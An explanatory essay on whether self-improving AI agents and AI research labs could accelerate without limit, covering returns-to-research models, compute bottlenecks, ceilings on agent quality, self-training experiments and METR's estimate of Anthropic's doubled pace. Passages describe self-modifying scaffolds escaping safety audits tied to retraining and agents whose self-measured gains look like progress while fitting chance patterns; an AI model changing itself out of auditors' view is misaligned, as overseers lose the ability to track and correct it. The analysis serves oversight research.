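Suppose a self-improving agent gains 2 points in its first round, and every later round brings q times the gain of the round before. Suppose also that the score, unlike a pass rate, has no upper limit. If q is below 1, the gains add up to

2/(1 − q)

| q | Gains in rounds 1 to 5 | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02, 0.82 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
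| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 2, 2.2, 2.42, 2.66, 2.93 | 12.2 | 2,328 |

At q = 0.8, the agent never gets more than 10 points above its starting score. At q = 1 it improves steadily, and above 1 its improvement accelerates.

When q is near 1, small differences in it change the total a lot. The total is 20 at q = 0.9 and 200 at q = 0.99. It is hard to tell from the early rounds whether improvement will accelerate, because after two rounds the agents with q = 0.8 and q = 1.1 are only 0.6 points apart, which is less than the noise in most tests of agents.

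Shrinking gains don't prove there is a ceiling. If the gains are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, each round adds less than the last, but the total still grows without limit, passing 10 in round 83 and 20 in round 12,367.

### The returns to research

Researchers have mostly debated acceleration for AI development as a whole, not for single agents. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do all AI research. A *software intelligence explosion* is an acceleration that comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more chips or more people. Better software lets the same computers run more or smarter automated researchers, who then write still better software. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work, which counteracts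 the acceleration.

Whether improvement accelerates depends on the *returns to research*, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If research is fully automated, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort. Each doubling of quality then takes less time than the last if r is above 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from economics. Software quality A grows at a rate proportional to

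E^λ / A^β

where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and r = λ/β.

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier estimates, which gives an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as today. Because the doubling times keep shrinking by the same ratio, infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. No real process could do that, and Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down at this extreme.

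Like q, r has a critical value of 1, but it concerns doublings instead of points. At r = 1, software quality doubles at a constant rate, which is already exponential growth. Below 1, growth slows but doesn't hit a ceiling. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, for example, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

### How large is r?

Most published estimates of r are too close to 1 to tell whether improvement could accelerate without limit. Davidson and Houlden estimated r for computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill also covered language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and Erdil and colleagues (2024) used computer chess. Tadepalli collected these estimates and added a new one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

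| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

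Tadepalli's estimate is the easiest to follow. The staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, and software improvements made AI about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed task each year. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of staff growth gives 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. However, published figures for the efficiency gain differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about this gain accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would occur.

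Tadepalli also separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is the amount of research a computer does on tasks that AI can already do, and *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion needs both. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. If AI could do every task but never became more efficient, the number of automated researchers would stay the same while ideas got harder to find.

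Capability seems to be improving fast enough, with a return of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because the ranges reflect disagreement between sources and the data come from a period when people did most of the research.

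Estimates of r from historical data could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some gains that researchers credit to software may have depended on bigger computers. The true r with fixed computing power would then be lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better scaffolds, and including these would raise r. Research effort is hard to measure too, and Ho and Whitfill measured it by counting the people who had published papers in a field. They consider the existing data and models flawed, including those behind their own estimates, and call for experiments.

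### Compute bottlenecks and the replies

Researchers test ideas with experiments, and experiments need computers. Suppose that research output is

2/(1/labour + 1/computing)

When labour and computing are both 1, output is 1. Increasing labour alone to 10 raises output to 1.8, and increasing it to 100 raises output to 1.98. Output cannot exceed 2, however much labour is added.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another, and is 0.5 in this example. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that extra labour always runs into such a limit if the elasticity is below 1. An explosion would then require each discovery to speed up later ones so strongly that a fixed number of human researchers could also have set it off. A software explosion looks possible if the elasticity is above 1. Their estimates range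 from no substitution to easy substitution, depending on how they treat experiments at the largest scale.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same computers could run more and more of them. Their argument holds only if small experiments remain informative about full-scale ones. If a company uses each efficiency gain to train a more capable model on the same computers, a full-scale experiment takes as much computing time as before. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far such predictions will extend.

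Time is another constraint, because a large training run can take three months or more. A company can avoid some of the wait by improving one model repeatedly after its main training. Davidson and Houlden weighed such obstacles and guessed that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting more than ten. Chan and colleagues also find an explosion plausible, but their article isn't an independent check, because its authors include Eth, Davidson, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

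### The Stationarity Dichotomy

For a single agent, the question is whether it runs out of useful changes to make. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, propose a criterion that they call the Stationarity Dichotomy. Let V₀ be the quality of the agent's work at the start, B the highest quality it can reach, and ηₜ the average gain in round t. If every round brings some gain, then

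η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An agent that starts at 60 points out of 100 has 40 points left to gain, so at most 40 rounds can each add a full point. As long as the maximum score stays fixed, the gains must shrink toward zero.

An agent that keeps gaining at least some fixed amount per round would eventually pass any ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that it can do this only if the set of changes it can make keeps growing. But a growing set does not guarantee such gains, because the new changes may bring smaller and smaller improvements.

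An agent can become able to check more changes even when its weights are frozen. Suppose the shop agent often can't tell whether its own edit or an unrelated fault broke the checkout tests. It writes a script that runs each test in isolation and keeps the script for later rounds. It can now check changes it couldn't check before. An auditor who looks only for retraining would miss this. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the leading companies' safety frameworks mostly tie new assessments to training, so a scaffold that changes between assessments can go unnoticed.

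If a program simply picks the best answer, adding agents doesn't raise the limit on quality, since the result can't be better than the best agent's. A majority vote can beat the best agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 workers built on two Claude models, a majority of them failed on 23 of 55 tasks, and there was at least one task that none of the 30 solved.

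### Does quality have a maximum?

The mathematics is simple and a proof checker confirmed it, so whether the criterion holds depends on its assumptions. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a frozen model can expand the range of tasks it can solve by rewriting its scaffold, but only up to some final ceiling. The Darwin Gödel Machine's progress with fixed weights is consistent with such an expansion but doesn't prove it, because the new scaffold may only have helped the agent solve tasks it could already have solved with more attempts.

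The claim that frozen weights impose a final ceiling is harder to defend. A frozen model that can run code could, in principle, train a second model and use it as a tool. If that tool counts as part of the scaffold, the frozen weights no longer limit what the whole system can do. Even without a second model, nobody knows how high the ceiling is, so its existence may be little comfort in practice.

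The most important assumption is that quality has a maximum. Suppose an agent's ability starts at 1 and doubles every round, and its pass rate is ability/(1 + ability). Its pass rates are then 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The gains in pass rate fall from 17 percentage points to 5, while the gains in ability double each time. The inequality applies to the pass rate but doesn't limit the underlying ability. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended goal would have no maximum.

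Without a maximum, the two cases also leave out a possibility. An agent's gains could shrink toward zero, as in 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, while their total still grows past any limit. The agent would then keep improving forever without sustaining a fixed gain per round, but it would not accelerate.

### Coding agents level off, and so do people

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a coding agent up to four rounds to fix each of 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite. They tested Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 with three kinds of feedback, running each combination five times on every problem, for a total of 1,650 runs. After the first attempt, the share of tests passed rose by an average of 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 points over the next three rounds with Sonnet, and by 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 points with Haiku.

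Four rounds are too few to estimate a ceiling. Each of Sonnet's gains was about 0.43 times the one before. If that continued, the agent would gain only another 2 points. Haiku's last gain was 0.92 times the one before, and at that ratio it would gain another 36 points.

The decline may have simpler causes than a fixed set of reachable changes. The loop stopped working on problems once their tests passed, and later rounds counted them as zero gain. Among attempts that still had room to improve, the share that did fell from 42% to 22% with Sonnet and from 16% to 9% with Haiku, but the remaining problems were also harder. In a third of the runs, the agent received no information about its previous attempt, so it started again instead of revising.

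The second set of data came from 401 sessions in which developers at a software company worked with AI. A session was a series of saved changes less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one change, the changes got smaller over the session, and each typically involved about 0.77 times as much code as the last. In 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, the factor was 0.86.

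The human sessions show that levelling off isn't specific to AI. People tend to make the big changes first and polish afterwards, whatever the limits of their tools. A slowdown within a session also doesn't rule out acceleration over years, since programmers can build a better tool in one session and use it in the next. The number of changed lines doesn't show whether the code improved, just as GPT-4o's endless rewrites of its own prompt didn't show that the prompt improved.

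Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to test their idea but have not run it. The experimenter would keep one model fixed and give it no tools at first, then let it run tests, then search code, and finally write and keep its own tools. At each level, the experimenter would count the tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that number stayed the same at every level, the added tools would not be expanding what the agent can do, and checking the weights would be enough.

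### When more capacity removes the guarantee

An agent that keeps expanding the range of rules it can learn may lose the ability to tell whether it is improving. Suppose the shop agent gives each order a risk score between −1 and 1 and uses a polynomial to separate fraudulent orders from honest ones. A straight line can switch between the two labels at only one score, and each additional degree allows one more switch. With 20 past orders, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any set of labels, including random ones. Matching all 20 labels is then no evidence that the agent will judge the next order correctly.

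If the agent raises the degree whenever its score on past orders improves, every step looks like progress. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, use polynomials to illustrate a general result. They measure the *capacity* of a family of rules by the largest number of examples for which the family contains a fitting rule however the examples are labelled. For polynomials of degree 19, that number is 20.

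Learning theorists call a family of rules learnable if enough examples guarantee finding a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever process generates the data. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if a single fixed limit bounds the capacity of every version it could become. Limiting only the version the agent currently uses is not enough, because its search through other versions can find one that fits the data by chance.

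The proposed gate accepts a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the agent's capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. In the standard theory, the possible error from fitting chance patterns is roughly proportional to √(capacity/examples). An agent can therefore keep the same guarantee as it grows if its data grows in proportion. If it quadruples its capacity, for example, it needs about four times as many examples.

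The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the process that generates them never changes. A shop whose customers react to the agent's decisions would violate these assumptions. The guarantee also covers the worst case, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still do well. Large neural networks, for example, have enough capacity to memorise random labels, yet they often predict well on real data.

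The result creates a difficulty for runaway improvement. By the Stationarity Dichotomy, an agent can escape diminishing gains only by extending its reach, but if that makes its capacity grow faster than its supply of data, its measured gains become less trustworthy. The two results define reach differently, so together they don't prove that safe acceleration is impossible. For example, a tool that only makes the agent faster need not add capacity.

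### Self-training that slowed down

Training experiments provide some direct evidence about whether gains shrink. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on its own correct solutions. Each task gave examples of a change to some text, and the model had to write a short program that made the same change to new text. An exact checker judged the programs without error, and no stronger model supplied answers.

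| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the first round | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Gain in the second round | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |

*Change in the share of 200 tasks solved within eight attempts, averaged over four training runs.*

According to Strozzi, the gains shrank in all four runs. In an earlier analysis of a single run, the gain on the hard tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.9 points, which Strozzi attributes to chance. That is plausible. With only two rounds, a few lucky answers can change the apparent trend.

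A more informative test gave the models more attempts at each task. With eight attempts, the trained model solved 53.0% of the easy tasks and the original model 46.0%. With 64 attempts, the original model was ahead, by 68.0% to 61.5%. The same reversal occurred on the hard tasks, and with 64 attempts the original model also beat the trained models from all four runs. Training helped the model find solutions it could already find, but in fewer attempts, and it narrowed the range of tasks the model could solve with many attempts.

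Strozzi's measurement is close to the one Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, except that Strozzi changed the weights instead of the scaffold. The result shows that changing a model's weights doesn't automatically extend its reach. The slowdown also differs from the collapses in other training experiments, because the model was still improving when Strozzi stopped.

An experiment with one small model and one kind of task can't settle the question for self-training in general. The loop kept only solutions the model had already found, and nothing encouraged the model to explore. Strozzi cites ProRL, a much longer reinforcement-learning experiment, in which the trained model solved problems the original had failed in every attempt. The original might have solved some of them with more attempts, since rare successes are easy to miss, but the trained model also had higher success rates when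 both models had many attempts.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reviewed other self-improvement systems and found that most level off quickly. They suggest that lasting improvement requires a system to simulate its own workings well enough to choose its own modifications. This adapts the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. There is no agreed way to measure this threshold in a language model, so it can't yet serve as a boundary on a phase diagram.

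### A laboratory at twice its former pace

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from a company rather than a self-improving agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

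METR based this estimate on an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic uses. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other ways of analysing the data. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks.

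METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Anthropic's employees estimate a much larger effect on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. If they were right, the gap between 12 and 2 would suggest serious bottlenecks elsewhere in the company.

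Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details could help other companies go faster, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

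Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration itself. McCandlish announced in his statement of 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against this policy.

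Chan and colleagues write that Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas. This doesn't show that progress has sped up, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace.

### What a doubled pace reveals about r

A laboratory is a self-improvement loop only in a loose sense. At Anthropic, people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. Companies also hire staff, buy computers and raise money, partly because their earlier models succeeded. METR is confident that a faster expansion of training compute did not cause the acceleration. But a software intelligence explosion would have to continue with no growth in computing power, and no leading laboratory has tried working without that growth.

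The pace alone can't reveal r, as the growth formula shows. Suppose that software quality rose fourfold over a year, that the pace of progress doubled, and that λ = 1. The value of r then depends on how much the total research effort grew, including the work done by AI:

| Growth in research effort | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 16-fold | 1.5 | 0.67 |

All three laboratories doubled their pace. If AI then took over all the research and nothing else became a bottleneck, progress would accelerate in the 4-fold case, continue at a constant rate of growth in the 8-fold case, and slow down in the 16-fold case. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how much useful research the AI systems did, which is much harder to measure than the share of code they wrote. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending between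 people, experiments and running AI researchers, because estimates of r depend on that division.
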